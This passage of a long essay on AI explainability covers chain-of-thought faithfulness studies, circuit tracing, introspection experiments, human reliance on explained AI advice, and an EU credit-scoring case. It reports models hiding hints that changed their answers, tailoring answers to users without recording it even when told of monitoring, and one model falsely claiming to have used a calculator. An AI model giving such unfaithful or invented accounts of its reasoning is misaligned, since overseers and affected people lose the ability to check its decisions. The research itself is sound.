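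This identifies a real difference, but the evidence for it is limited. The follow-up studies show that people stick to the choices they have defended, not that they apply the same reasons to new cases. To support the latter claim, Peters relies partly on the fact that people seldom accuse each other of inconsistency. But even the people best placed to notice inconsistency often lack the information to do so. For example, applicants whom a loan officer has refused rarely meet to compare the reasons he gave them.

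A commitment also comes too late to help the person who prompted it, as Peters acknowledges when he says that people can't change the past. It may even harm people judged later. Suppose the loan officer refuses a man because he is unshaven, but sincerely explains that the man hasn't been in his job for long. If the officer then feels bound to refuse everyone who has recently changed jobs, he will be more predictable, but only because he now treats a mistaken explanation of one decision as a rule for others.

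Peters concludes only that people are sometimes more transparent than algorithms. In *Living with Uncertainty*, Peters (2024) suggests that requiring complete transparency from AI before scientists trust its output may be too demanding, since science done entirely by people also involves uncertainty.

### Can a language model commit itself?

Peters's contrast depends on two features of the tools he discusses. The explainer is separate from the decision-maker, and the explanation does not feed back into the decisions. Neither has to be true of a language model that states its reasons before it acts. The same network writes the reasons and the verdict. It produces text one piece at a time, and each piece becomes part of the input for those that follow. If it writes that an applicant's account is too new and then refuses her, the sentence about the account could have helped cause the refusal.

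The sentence can also affect later decisions in the same conversation. If the bank asks about a second applicant with a new account, the model's earlier reason is still in its input and may push it towards another refusal. This resembles the recruiter who tries to be consistent. It is unclear how much a stated reason influences the verdict, because a model could write one reason and decide on other grounds.

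A person who gives a reason for a decision normally remains committed to it the next day, but a model may not. Suppose a bank uses a model to assess 1,000 applicants, each in a separate conversation. The reason the model gives for the first decision has no effect on the second unless the bank saves it and supplies it again. The model may still treat both applicants the same way because its parameters have not changed, but this does not show commitment to the reason, since the model would have been just as consistent without giving one.

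Criticism also affects people and language models differently. The recruiter doesn't want to lose her colleagues' respect, so she has a motive to keep her word when nobody is watching. A language model may change its answer if a customer complains of inconsistency, but it could do so whether or not the complaint is fair, and the change may disappear when the conversation ends. Developers can train a model to decide in line with the reasons it states, which would give it a more lasting disposition to do so and serve some of the purpose that social criticism serves for people.

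A bank could also commit itself to the reasons its model gives. It could record them, check whether later decisions fit them, and reopen the cases that don't. Customers could then hold the bank to those reasons, even if the model had no memory of giving them.

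## Can language models say why they decided as they did?

If a bank wants to hold itself to the reasons its language model gives, it needs to know whether those reasons influenced the decisions. Methods such as SHAP compute an explanation from outside the model, using a formula that defines what each number means. A language model writes its own explanation as fluently as it writes anything else, but no formula connects that explanation to the computation behind the verdict. "Her account was too new" might be the real cause of a refusal, or it might just be the kind of thing loan officers tend to write about such applicants.

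Many current models write a chain of thought, a series of reasoning steps, before they answer, and these steps can influence the answer. An explanation that a customer asks for afterwards comes too late to influence it. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) doubts that models' explanations of themselves reflect genuine introspection, partly because models tend to go along with what a user seems to want. It also points out that the same model may give a different answer and explanation when someone repeats the question, so a single run is weak evidence.

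### Planting a hint

Researchers usually test such explanations by adding a hint to the prompt. Suppose a model answers A to a multiple-choice question. The researchers ask again, adding that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is B, and the model switches to B. If its written reasoning discusses only the subject matter, it omits the hint, which probably changed the answer.

Miles Turpin and colleagues made this test well known in 2023. In one version, they showed the model several solved examples in which the correct option was always (A), and the model then tended to choose (A) for the new question too. Biases like this lowered accuracy on 13 reasoning tasks by as much as 36 percentage points, while the written reasoning gave other grounds for the wrong answers.

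Developers had not yet trained those models to reason at length. In 2025, Anthropic researchers tested six kinds of hint on two models that had this training. Young (2026) reports in *Lie to Me* that when a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint only 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 only 39%. The chains of thought that left out the hint were longer than the others, so lack of space is unlikely to be the main reason for the omissions.

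Young then gave the same kinds of hint to 12 reasoning models whose parameters anyone can download. The rates ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, so the low figures from 2025 don't hold for every model. The rate also depends on the hint. Young cites a study of logic puzzles in which DeepSeek-R1 mentioned 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. Small differences between models mean little, because three ways of classifying the same 10,276 cases gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart.

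A keyword search found mentions of the hint in about 87.5% of the models' chains of thought but only 28.6% of their final answers. Young suspects that the models suppress the information. A simpler possibility is that final answers are short and usually leave out the working. Either way, the lower figure is the relevant one for a bank's customer, who would normally see only the final answer.

A bank's files may contain plenty that could sway a model, even though nobody plants hints in them. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, tested something closer to ordinary use. They gave 15 models questions such as how a county board should vote on resettling Afghan refugees, along with evidence of what the user would like to hear. The evidence was either a plain summary of the user's views or raw material,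 such as emails, from which the model had to infer them. It appeared either in the user's message or in the output of a software tool. A chain of thought counted as disclosure only if it recorded a decision to tailor the answer to the user's views, not if it merely mentioned them.

All 15 models recorded this decision less often when they had to infer the preference, and also when the evidence came through a tool rather than a message. The difference between message and tool ranged from 8 to 77 percentage points. Telling the models that someone would monitor their reasoning did not reliably reduce it.

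Let F be the share of answers that follow the user's preference, and V the share of those whose chain of thought records the decision. The share of all answers that follow the preference without any record is then

U = F × (1 − V)

If half the answers follow the preference and 40% of those record the decision, U is 0.5 × 0.6, or 30%. Each question has only two sides, so some of these answers may match the preference by coincidence, with no decision to record. Gema and colleagues left out questions on which a model took a firm side without any cue, which makes such coincidences less common but doesn't rule them out. If vaguer cues also sway models less, coincidences could account for part of the pattern.

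Still, the result should worry a bank. If its model searches a loan officer's emails and finds signs that he wants to refuse an applicant, the model's reasoning may be less likely to mention his influence than if he had typed his opinion into the request.

### Incomplete or false?

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, argue that hint tests confuse incomplete explanations with inaccurate ones. A chain of thought compresses a very large computation into a few sentences, so it has to omit most of the causes, as people's explanations do, but what it includes may still be accurate.

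To test this, they took chains of thought that didn't mention a hint and replaced each one with three dots. In many settings, more than 20% of the answers changed, and in one setting 60% did. The text therefore often helped produce the answer, but that doesn't make the text true. An argument can push a model towards B even if the model would never have produced that argument without the professor's opinion.

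They also generated many explanations for each question and calculated the chance that at least one of them mentions the hint. If c of n explanations mention it, the chance for a random selection of k is

1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. With the professor's hint, this chance rose to nearly 90% for one small model after 16 attempts, while the other two stayed below 50%. Hints hidden in formatting hardly benefited from more attempts. Zaman and Srivastava conclude that much of the apparent unfaithfulness is really incompleteness.

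This seems too generous. If each explanation has a 10% chance of mentioning the hint, 16 independent attempts have an 81% chance of producing at least one mention, but someone who reads a single explanation has a 90% chance of not learning about the hint. An incomplete explanation can also do as much harm as a false one. If a model refuses an applicant mainly because of her postcode but mentions only her new account, she will contest the wrong reason.

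### Predicting the next answer

An explanation can omit a great deal and still help people to anticipate what a model will do. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, measured this for 18 models. Each model judged a case, for instance whether a patient has heart disease, and explained its answer. Other language models then tried to predict its answer for a similar patient, first without the explanation and then with it. The score is

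gain = (accuracy with − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If predictions are right 80% of the time without the explanation and 85% with it, the gain is 5 of a possible 20 percentage points, or 25%. The measured gains ranged from 11% to 37%. So the explanations contain information about how the models decide, but even the best left almost two-thirds of the wrong predictions uncorrected.

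Between 5% and 15% of the explanations were highly misleading, meaning that all five predicting models got the next answer wrong. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose between driving straight on, which would kill four men, and swerving, which would kill four women. It drove straight on and cited a principle against taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the sexes, it swerved into the four men. Such cases were not typical. In income predictions, misleading explanations were more common when education or occupation changed, but not when sex or race did. Mayne and colleagues think the models mostly struggle to describe how they use the most relevant factors, rather than hiding prejudice.

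A model's own explanation also helped more than an explanation from another model that had given the same answer, even when the other model was stronger. Mayne and colleagues infer that models have some privileged knowledge of themselves. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues found no evidence of this in *Would this change your answer?* (2026). They trained two small models to predict how edits to a prompt would change a model's behaviour, and each learned to predict the other's behaviour as accurately as its own. The experiments differ in several ways, so both results may be right. A model's explanation could also help without the model having observed its own workings, because a model that gives a lot of weight to age may be more likely to write about age.

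Karvonen and colleagues found causes mainly by experiment. When describing a piece of code, Gemma-3-27B gave the wrong range for a random number in 26 of 30 responses. The code's inputs had the misleading names "max" and "min". With the inputs renamed "a" and "b", the model made the mistake in only 1 of 30 responses. A full investigation of this kind costs about one or two dollars and doesn't rely on the model's account of itself.

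### How a model adds 36 and 59

Researchers can also compare an explanation with the computation inside the model. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) did this for Claude 3.5 Haiku in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, using a method called circuit tracing.

Individual neurons in a language model tend to have many unrelated functions, so it is hard to learn much by studying them one at a time. The researchers therefore train a "replacement model", which imitates parts of the original using 30 million "features". Only a few features are active at once, and many correspond to a recognisable idea, such as Texas. A companion paper, *Circuit Tracing*, describes this model in detail. For a given prompt, a program draws an attribution graph, a diagram of how the active features affect each other and the output, and removes the minor features. People then label the remaining features by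 reading texts that activate them, and group similar ones. Finally, the researchers change those features in the original model to see whether it behaves as the graph predicts.

When Claude completed "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", the graph showed a path from Dallas to Texas to Austin. When the researchers replaced the Texas features with California ones, the model answered "Sacramento".

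For 36 + 59, the graph showed two pathways working in parallel. One estimated that the sum was near 92. The other used the last digits, 6 and 9, to determine that the sum ended in 5. The number ending in 5 that is closest to 92 is 95, which was the model's answer. But when the researchers asked the model how it had reached 95, it described the method children learn at school: add 6 and 9 to get 15, carry the 1, then add the tens.

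This description is a good justification of the answer, since anyone can follow the steps and confirm that 95 is right, but it is mostly false as an explanation of how the model got there. The model did use something like a memorised sum of 6 and 9, but the graph showed that it made a rough estimate instead of carrying. Lindsey and colleagues think the description differs from the calculation because the model learned to explain arithmetic by imitating people's explanations, and learned to do arithmetic by a separate process that nobody described to it. The shoppers who invented reasons for choosing identical stockings may have done something similar by citing the reasons people usually have.

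Written reasoning can also match the computation. When Claude had to find the square root of 0.64, the graph showed it working out the square root of 64, as it had written in its chain of thought. But when it had to multiply the cosine of 23,423 by 5, it couldn't calculate the cosine and claimed to have used a calculator, which it didn't have. In another version, the user suggested that the final answer was 4, and Claude worked backwards, dividing 4 by 5 and presenting the result, 0.8, as the cosine.

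These examples are cases where the method worked. Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs give satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they have tried, and that even then the graphs capture only a small fraction of what the model does. The graphs also don't explain why the model attends to one part of a prompt rather than another, so they can't show why Claude used the suggested answer at all.

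The work is also slow. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) reports that understanding the circuits for a prompt of only tens of words takes a few hours of human effort. A loan file may contain thousands of words. Automation should help. *ADAG* (2026) groups features by comparing what affects them and what they affect. In *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026) used a language model to label and group features for 3 to 61 cents a graph. It found the intermediate step in 97 of 100 questions like the one about Dallas, but its labels for arithmetic were too coarse to show how the model under study adds. Cheaper labels also wouldn't resolve Pafla and colleagues' worry that researchers may be reading their own categories into the model.

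Other tools that read a model's internal activity have done worse at explaining ordinary behaviour. Karvonen and colleagues gave three of them to an AI system that had to predict the effects of edits to a prompt, and none improved its predictions. The tools' output usually included both the cause and the behaviour, but one tool's output linked them in only 0.6% of the cases where the edit mattered. The researchers did not test circuit tracing, which is designed to find such links.

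### Can a model detect its own internal states?

The addition case suggests that Claude 3.5 Haiku had no access to its method. In more direct tests of whether models can detect anything about their internal activity, researchers have changed that activity and asked the models about it.

In one such experiment, described in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), researchers recorded a model's activity while it processed text in capital letters and subtracted its activity on a comparison text. They then added the difference to the model's activity while asking whether it noticed an injected thought. At the right layer and strength, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 noticed and correctly named the injected concept about 20% of the time.

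An injected concept also makes related words more likely, so a model that had already written about shouting could guess the concept from its own text. The follow-up paper *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) therefore gives credit only if the model reports noticing something before or as it names the concept.

Models may detect more than they report. In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) injected concepts into the earlier part of a conversation with a Qwen model. The model normally denied that anything had happened, but signs of detection appeared inside the network and faded in its last layers. When the prompt included a document arguing that AI introspection is possible, detection rose from 0.3% to 39.9%, while false alarms rose by only 0.6%. The model could also partly tell nine concepts apart. Its answers carried 1.05 bits of information about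 which concept the researchers had injected, compared with about 3.17 bits for perfect identification of nine equally common concepts.

These surprising results count against the view that models' statements about themselves are only imitations of human ones, but they fall far short of showing that models can explain their decisions. To explain that the applicant was refused because of their postcode, a model would have to detect both that the postcode was active in its computation and that the postcode caused the refusal. The experiments test only the first ability, using concepts that researchers deliberately made strong enough for the model to detect.

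### Tacit knowledge in a network

If a model can't report how it adds, one could describe its method as tacit knowledge. Budding (2025), in *What Do Large Language Models Know?*, argues that this can be literally true, in a sense that the philosopher Martin Davies defined in 1990. Davies wanted something between a rule that a programmer has written into a system and a rule that merely happens to fit its behaviour. He set three conditions:

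1. The system's inputs and outputs have meanings.
2. Inputs that follow the same pattern of meaning produce their outputs through a common cause inside the system.
3. Those inputs share some physical property that engages the common cause.

Two networks could both answer "Paris" to every question about where the Eiffel Tower is. If one has memorised the answer to each question separately, while the other uses a single internal mechanism for all of them, only the second could have tacit knowledge. A change to its mechanism would alter all its answers about the tower at once.

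Davies thought neural networks failed the third condition. A network represents "coffee" slightly differently in "drinking coffee" and "a cup of coffee", so the two representations may have no single property in common. Budding replies that similarity is enough. Language models represent words with related meanings by similar lists of numbers, which can lead the model to process them in the same way. But similar inputs don't have to be processed in the same way, so her case depends mostly on evidence for the second condition.

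That evidence comes from Kevin Meng and colleagues, who edited the parameters of an older model, GPT-J, so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in another city. The change carried over to differently worded questions and left most unrelated answers unchanged, as one would expect if the edit had altered a common cause of the model's answers about the tower's location. Budding calls this evidence preliminary. Some edits failed to carry over or affected other facts, and later researchers found that edits elsewhere in the network worked about as well, so it is unclear where the fact is stored.

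Claude's addition features may be a better example. The feature for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9 was also active in a table of astronomical measurements and in a citation of volume 36 of a journal. To predict the year the volume was published, the model in effect added 36 to 1959 and got 1995. When researchers replaced this feature with the one for adding two numbers ending in 9, the predicted year became 1998. The model thus seems to use one mechanism for many tasks with the same arithmetic pattern.

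This knowledge is tacit because nobody can read it directly off the parameters, but once researchers have found it, they can state it in a sentence. Budding also describes a stronger kind of tacit knowledge, in which the structures that guide a system have no meaningful description even in principle. Circuit tracing can't easily show whether language models have this stronger kind, because it depends on features that people can label. When tracing fails on a prompt, there may be no description to find, or the tools may still be too crude to find it.

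## Do explanations help people judge a system's advice?

When the sepsis software flags a baby who looks well to the doctor, she has to decide whether to believe the alarm. The software's list of three factors helps if it makes her more likely to follow a correct alarm, and more likely to reject a false one, than she would be with the alarm alone. An explanation can fail this test even if it is faithful to the model or convincing to the doctor.

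Better accuracy is not enough to pass the test. Let p be the share of advice that is correct, a the chance that someone follows correct advice, and b the chance that she follows wrong advice. If there are only two possible answers, rejecting wrong advice means giving the right answer, so

accuracy = p × a + (1 − p) × (1 − b)

Suppose 90% of a system's advice is correct, and an explanation makes people 10 percentage points more likely to follow any advice, right or wrong. Their accuracy rises by 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 10 = 8 percentage points, even though they catch fewer of the system's mistakes.

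Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, reviewed experiments in which explanations had improved people's decisions, and found that in each case the AI would have done better by itself. In one, people recognised fake hotel reviews 51% of the time alone and 75% of the time with a model's help, but the model alone scored 87%, so participants would have done better on average by always agreeing with it.

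### A visible model whose mistakes people missed

In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018), Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues tested models so simple that they need no separate explanation. In the first of their four experiments, 1,250 people estimated the prices of New York apartments, most of them with help from a model that added up weighted features. Some could see the weights, while others saw only the predicted price. The model used either two features or eight, but its predictions for the test apartments were almost always the same, so any difference in people's behaviour came from how the researchers presented the model.

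People who saw the weights of the two-feature model were the best at guessing its predictions. But they followed it no more closely than people who saw an eight-feature model without its weights. Following it more closely would have helped them on ordinary apartments, where the model was more accurate than they were.

The last apartment was invented and had one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model priced it too high because it added $350,000 for every bathroom. People who could see that weight corrected the price less than people who could not. Seeing an exact and complete account of how the model worked, including the cause of its error, made them worse at noticing the error.

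The same thing happened with 750 new participants and prices closer to the American average. The researchers suspected that the numbers had distracted people from the odd layout. In a later experiment, they added a note to some screens that the apartment was unusual, and the disadvantage of seeing the weights essentially disappeared. People also corrected the visible model better when they had to estimate each price before seeing the model, though neither change gave them new information about how it worked.

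### Good arguments for wrong answers

Bansal and colleagues designed their own experiment to discourage people from blindly agreeing with the AI. They recruited 1,626 online workers for three tasks: judging whether beer reviews were positive, doing the same for book reviews, and answering logic questions from a law school entrance test. The AI was about as accurate as the workers, and for the reviews the largest bonuses went to people who did better than the AI. Some workers saw the AI's recommendation and its confidence, while others also saw an explanation. For the reviews, the explanation was highlighted words or phrases that LIME or one of the researchers had picked out. For the logic questions, it was a short argument for the recommended answer.

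The AI's help improved people's accuracy on all three tasks (beer reviews, book reviews and logic questions), but adding explanations did not significantly improve it further. On the beer reviews, people scored 82% alone, 89% with the AI's recommendation and confidence, and 88% when highlighted words were added as an explanation. On the beer reviews and logic questions, explanations of the recommended answer tended to raise accuracy when the AI was right and lower it when the AI was wrong. On the book reviews, however, explanations helped when the AI was wrong. Most people could see those mistakes for themselves, so they may have learned to be suspicious.

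The arguments for the logic questions were justifications, not explanations, because they had nothing to do with how the AI reached its answer. One of the researchers condensed them from a preparation book and invented a supporting argument for each wrong answer, so that any answer the AI recommended had a reasonable-sounding argument behind it. A language model can write such arguments in seconds.

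*Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (2026) reanalyses these data, pooling the people who saw explanations with those who did not. The last two columns below are in percentage points, and the final one is calculated from the other figures.

| Task | People alone | AI alone | People with AI | Change when the AI was right | Change when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Book reviews | 87.7% | 84.0% | 91.2% | +6.3 | about −11 |
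| Beer reviews | 81.5% | 84.0% | 88.9% | +11.3 | about −13 |
| Logic questions | 58.2% | 65.0% | 69.3% | +24.7 | about −14 |

The AI answered 23 items wrong in all, and on every one people did worse with its help than without it. If people had accepted all the correct advice and otherwise answered as they would have alone, they would have scored 96.9%, 97.8% and 85.5%. They achieved between 21% and 38% of the possible improvement over whichever did better alone, the people or the AI, which left plenty of room for explanations to help.

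### Heatmaps that pointed at the wrong thing

Doctors probably care more about a diagnosis than online workers do about beer reviews. In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) gave 457 American clinicians descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, including chest X-rays. The clinicians judged how likely each of pneumonia, heart failure and chronic lung disease was to be the cause. They did this for two patients without AI, three with an ordinary model, and three with a model the researchers had deliberately biased. Half the clinicians also saw explanations as heatmaps, which highlight the parts of the X-ray the model relied on.

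| | Change in accuracy without heatmaps | Change in accuracy with heatmaps |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Biased model | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

The changes are measured from a starting accuracy of 73%. With the biased model, the heatmaps recovered 2.3 points before rounding, which was not statistically significant. The true effect could be anything from a loss of 2.7 points to a gain of 7.2, so the heatmaps may have helped a little, but they clearly did not restore all the lost accuracy.

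In *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, Malcom and Smith report that one of the biased models predicted pneumonia for patients aged 80 or over, and that the heatmaps highlighted irrelevant signs such as low bone density. The heatmaps therefore contained a clue to the bias, as the word "Posting" was in Ribeiro and colleagues' newsgroup classifier, but this clue was much harder to interpret. A clinician who sees a coloured patch over some bone has to work out that the model is using the patient's age, decide that age is a bad reason in this case, and then make the diagnosis without the model.

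### Where the evidence stands now

More recent reviews have mostly confirmed that explanations add little. Haag (2026), in *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, combined the results of 27 articles on classification tasks. People did better with explained advice than with no help, but this includes the benefit of the advice itself. Compared with unexplained advice, explained advice improved performance only slightly, based on data from 7,706 participants. The type of explanation (feature attributions, counterfactuals or similar examples) made no significant difference. Studies with a higher risk of bias tended to report larger gains.

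A much larger analysis looks more favourable. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, used AI agents to find and read experiments on generative AI, and collected 1,955 results from 420 papers. On average, people with AI did about half a standard deviation better than people alone, but about a third of a standard deviation worse than the better of people alone and AI alone. AI improved people's performance more in experiments where it gave an explanation.

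This doesn't show that the explanations caused the improvement, because the experiments being compared may also differ in their tasks, participants and AI systems. Vaccaro and colleagues call the comparison exploratory. Explanations could also produce this result just by making people follow the AI's advice more often, since AI helped people most when it was better than they were. Haag's comparison is more suitable, but it also measures overall performance rather than how people respond to good and bad advice separately.

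Results from medicine are similar. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a systematic review, rates only eight of its studies, or 15.7%, as having a low risk of bias. In one of these, 35 neurosurgeons read brain scans with 82.5% accuracy unaided, 87.7% with an AI's prediction, and 88.5% with both the prediction and a heatmap. The improvement from adding the heatmap was not statistically significant.

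Some studies that favour explanations could not have shown whether people would accept incorrect advice. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* used only cases in which the advice was correct, as its limitations section states, so a participant who always agreed with the advice would have got a perfect score.

Some results are better. The review *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* describes an experiment in which clinicians received some wrong advice, and explanations improved a combined measure of accepting good advice and rejecting bad advice. But the review also lists this experiment among three in which clinicians' reliance on AI was sometimes linked to over-reliance or similar biases. In *Investigating the role of AI explanations in lay individuals’ comprehension*, a study of lay people reading radiology reports, some participants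 started with a wrong answer and received a wrong prediction from the AI. The explanation for that prediction did not persuade them of it, and instead moved their judgements towards the right answer.

It may also help to explain where a system tends to go wrong, rather than explaining each verdict. In *Beyond Predictions*, Behzad, Gurney and colleagues (2025) trained a decision tree on the mistakes of a model that predicts people's incomes, so that users could be told when it was likely to be wrong. Information about the model's performance improved people's decisions, and information about its strengths and weaknesses brought their trust closer to the level its performance justified. In the apartment experiment, the equivalent would be telling people that the model overprices apartments with more bathrooms than bedrooms, which is easier to use than eight weights.

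In *Knowing (Not) to Know*, experts could delegate each prediction to an AI. Seeing an initial explanation of how the AI generally made predictions gave them a more accurate idea of their own ability, which led them to delegate more often and more effectively. So an explanation can help people recognize when not to trust their own judgement, even if it doesn't help them find the flaw in a particular piece of advice.

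This evidence gives little reason to expect that adding a standard explanation to each verdict will protect people from a system's mistakes, though it doesn't rule out that some explanation could. Warnings about known weaknesses look more promising, but far fewer experiments have tested them, and somebody has to discover the weaknesses first.

### Radiologists who questioned the AI

Experiments usually give people a minute or so for each case and no way to investigate. For *To Engage or Not to Engage with AI for Critical Judgments*, Lebovitz, Lifshitz-Assaf and Levina (2022) observed how radiologists in three departments of a large American hospital used AI in their daily work. The departments used it to diagnose lung cancer, diagnose breast cancer and assess children's bone age.

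In all three departments, the AI's results often conflicted with a radiologist's first judgement and came without reasons, which left the radiologist less certain. Only those diagnosing lung cancer regularly took the AI's results into account in their final decisions. They related the results to what they already knew and tried to reconcile the two, which Lebovitz and colleagues call "AI interrogation practices". In the other departments, radiologists either ignored the AI or accepted its results without much reflection.

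So professionals can sometimes do for themselves part of what an explanation should do. But this took the lung radiologists a lot of time, and they were already overworked. This approach may also suit some tasks better than others. A radiologist can look again at a spot that software marks on a scan, but a bare estimate of a child's bone age gives her less to examine.

The study doesn't establish that the lung radiologists made better diagnoses as a result. It is sensible to question advice from a source that is sometimes wrong, but people can also talk themselves into a mistake. The study also covered just three departments, which used different tools, so it is hard to tell whether the habits of the staff made the difference.

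### Explaining a court's AI

Explanations have a much clearer effect on how people feel about a decision. ResponseSource's November 2026 press release, *People trust unfavourable AI-assisted court decisions*, describes a study by researchers at University College Dublin and Trinity College Dublin. They asked 859 UK adults to imagine that a court had ruled against them with the help of AI. One group got an explanation of how the AI worked, another got an explanation of how it had reached its recommendation, and a third got none.

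On a seven-point scale, confidence that the process was reliable rose from 2.82 without an explanation to 4.22 with one. Intention to appeal fell from 5.26 to 4.46 among people who learned how the AI worked, and to 4.33 among those who learned how it had reached its recommendation. The researchers think explanations make the process seem fairer, mainly by showing respect. Respect accounted for 61–72% of the link between explanations and trust.

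An explanation may be a good way for a court to show people the respect they deserve, but the study measured trust without measuring whether the ruling merited it. Deciding not to appeal saves a person time and money if the ruling was right, but if it was wrong, the explanation has led her to give up her chance to contest it. The participants had no way to check what they read, so a false explanation might have worked just as well. A general description of the AI reduced the intention to appeal almost as much as an account of the recommendation itself, although the general description would be much less useful for finding a mistake in the case.

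In an online experiment with 929 people, Pfeuffer found that a favourable outcome was the strongest single predictor of whether they trusted an AI's decision about allocating resources and thought it fair. This makes it notable that explanations in the Dublin study raised trust among people who had lost.

Reijers (2026), in *Explainable AI as a Rhetorical Technology*, accepts that such explanations are rhetoric but denies that this makes them bad. Courts and assemblies have always needed rhetoric, and in Reijers's view its value depends on whether it encourages the civic virtues that suit the setting. That seems a fair defence of persuasion in a courtroom, where an opponent can reply, but a losing party who reads an explanation alone at home gets only one side.

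### Why willing people can fail to explain

A poor explanation or an inattentive reader could be to blame in all these cases. Truong, Puranam and Tsetlin (2025) argue in *Why Trust in AI May Be Inevitable* that explanation can fail even when both sides are honest, motivated and able to communicate perfectly, and already share relevant knowledge. They may run out of time before they find the knowledge they share.

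In their model, the explainer knows N concepts, one of which is the idea she wants to convey. To convey it, she has to connect it to a concept that her listener already has. There are K of these, but neither person knows which they are. She tries one concept at a time. In the simplest version, where each of her concepts connects directly to every other, the average number of attempts she needs is

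N / (K + 1)

If she knows 300 concepts and shares 9 of them with her listener, she needs 30 attempts on average. With 29 shared concepts, she needs 10. If she knows 600 concepts but still shares only 9, she needs 60, so greater expertise can make her harder to understand.

Each attempt takes time, and each failure is evidence that the two have less in common than they hoped. Suppose they begin by treating every possible amount of overlap as equally likely. The first attempt then has a 1/2 chance of success, the second has a 1/3 chance if the first fails, and the third has a 1/4 chance if both fail. (Truong and colleagues give a slightly lower figure for the second attempt, apparently because of an algebra error.) If success is worth £10 to them and each attempt takes £3 worth of their time, the first two attempts are worth £5 and £3.33 on average, but the third is worth only £2.50. They should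 therefore give up after two failures, even though the next concept might have worked. People who start out confident that they share a fair amount will rationally persist for longer.

Truong and colleagues give the example of an engineer who has to explain a random forest, a model that combines many decision trees, to a doctor. The engineer might start with the mathematics of gradient descent, which random forests don't normally use. It would be better to start by comparing the model to getting several opinions, because doctors often ask for a second one. Both people know enough for this comparison to work, but the consultation may end before the engineer thinks of it.

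The model doesn't let the explainer find out what the listener knows before choosing where to begin, as a good teacher would, or let the listener say which part he didn't follow. Truong and colleagues describe their version as the most favourable case for explanation, but an explainer who has to pick concepts without this information is at a serious disadvantage. The model shows that lack of time alone can make an explanation fail, but not how often this happens in practice, which probably depends on whether the listener can ask questions.

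They conclude that people will sometimes have to trust AI systems on their record, as they trust calculators. But they argue that someone who merely trusts an answer can't adapt it to a new problem or teach it to anyone else. A language model's easy but spurious explanations may also lead people to trust it more than they should, and then to ask it for fewer explanations.

### What AlphaZero taught grandmasters

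Sometimes the listener has no word or concept for what the system has learned. In a study released in 2023, Lisa Schut and colleagues looked for knowledge of this kind in AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program that learned chess only by playing against itself, and tried to teach some of it to four leading grandmasters.

The researchers first searched AlphaZero's internal activity for patterns that distinguished the lines of play it preferred from those it rejected. They kept a pattern as a concept only if a second program could learn it from example positions and it was more typical of AlphaZero's games than of human games. They then chose positions that illustrated each concept especially well.

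The grandmasters first looked for the best move in a set of these positions. They then studied positions of the same kind together with AlphaZero's moves, and finally tried new positions that illustrated the same concepts. All four chose AlphaZero's move more often than they had at the start, although nobody had given them a definition or a rule. Polanyi's radiology students learned in much the same way, but with a professor to guide them.

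The experiment was very small. It also had no comparison group that practised without seeing AlphaZero's moves, so some of the improvement may have come from getting used to strange positions. The researchers had also discarded any concept that the second program couldn't learn from examples. The results therefore suggest that people can learn some of a machine's unstated knowledge, but not that they could learn all of it. Grandmasters are also unusually well prepared to learn, because they already see far more in a position than beginners do.

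The players' scores measured how often they agreed with AlphaZero. That is a reasonable standard in chess because the program plays better than any person. In a hospital, the same method could teach doctors to agree with an X-ray model that is biased about patients over 80. The doctors would then share the bias without having stated it as a rule that a colleague could object to.

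## What must people be told by law, and can they use it to contest a decision?

An Austrian woman, called CK in the court papers, wanted a mobile phone contract for €10 a month. The operator refused because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria, a credit reference agency, had found her credit standing too low. She asked how the agency had reached this result. The dispute eventually went to the EU's highest court, the Court of Justice, which recounts the history in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025).

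The agency gave CK a score and told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting". She couldn't tell from this whether her age, for example, had helped or harmed her. *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025), a post on a consumer-law blog, notes that her credit score was good, which makes the refusal even harder to understand. Austria's data protection authority ordered the agency to tell her more. The agency replied that the rest was a trade secret, but in 2019 a federal court ruled that the agency had broken the law. The agency still disclosed nothing more, and the City Council of Vienna, which had to enforce the ruling, decided that the agency had already done enough.

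CK sued again, and a Vienna court asked an expert what the agency should give her. The expert listed the personal data the agency had used, the formula, the value it had given her for each factor, and the ranges within which different data get the same value (everyone in their thirties might get the same points for age). The expert also wanted her to have a list of the scores the agency had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check what the agency told her.

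The Vienna court then asked the Court of Justice of the European Union what the law requires. According to the EU court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the agency must describe the procedure and principles it "actually applied", so that CK can understand which of her data it used and how. It may be appropriate to tell her how far different data would have changed the result, which is roughly a counterfactual explanation. Sending her only the algorithm is not enough, because that would not be concise and intelligible. If the agency thinks the information includes trade secrets, it must show them to a regulator or court, which decides how much she may see. Rijo (2026) reports in *Explaining automated decision-making* that an Austrian court applied this ruling in May 2025 and gave a credit agency four weeks to comply.

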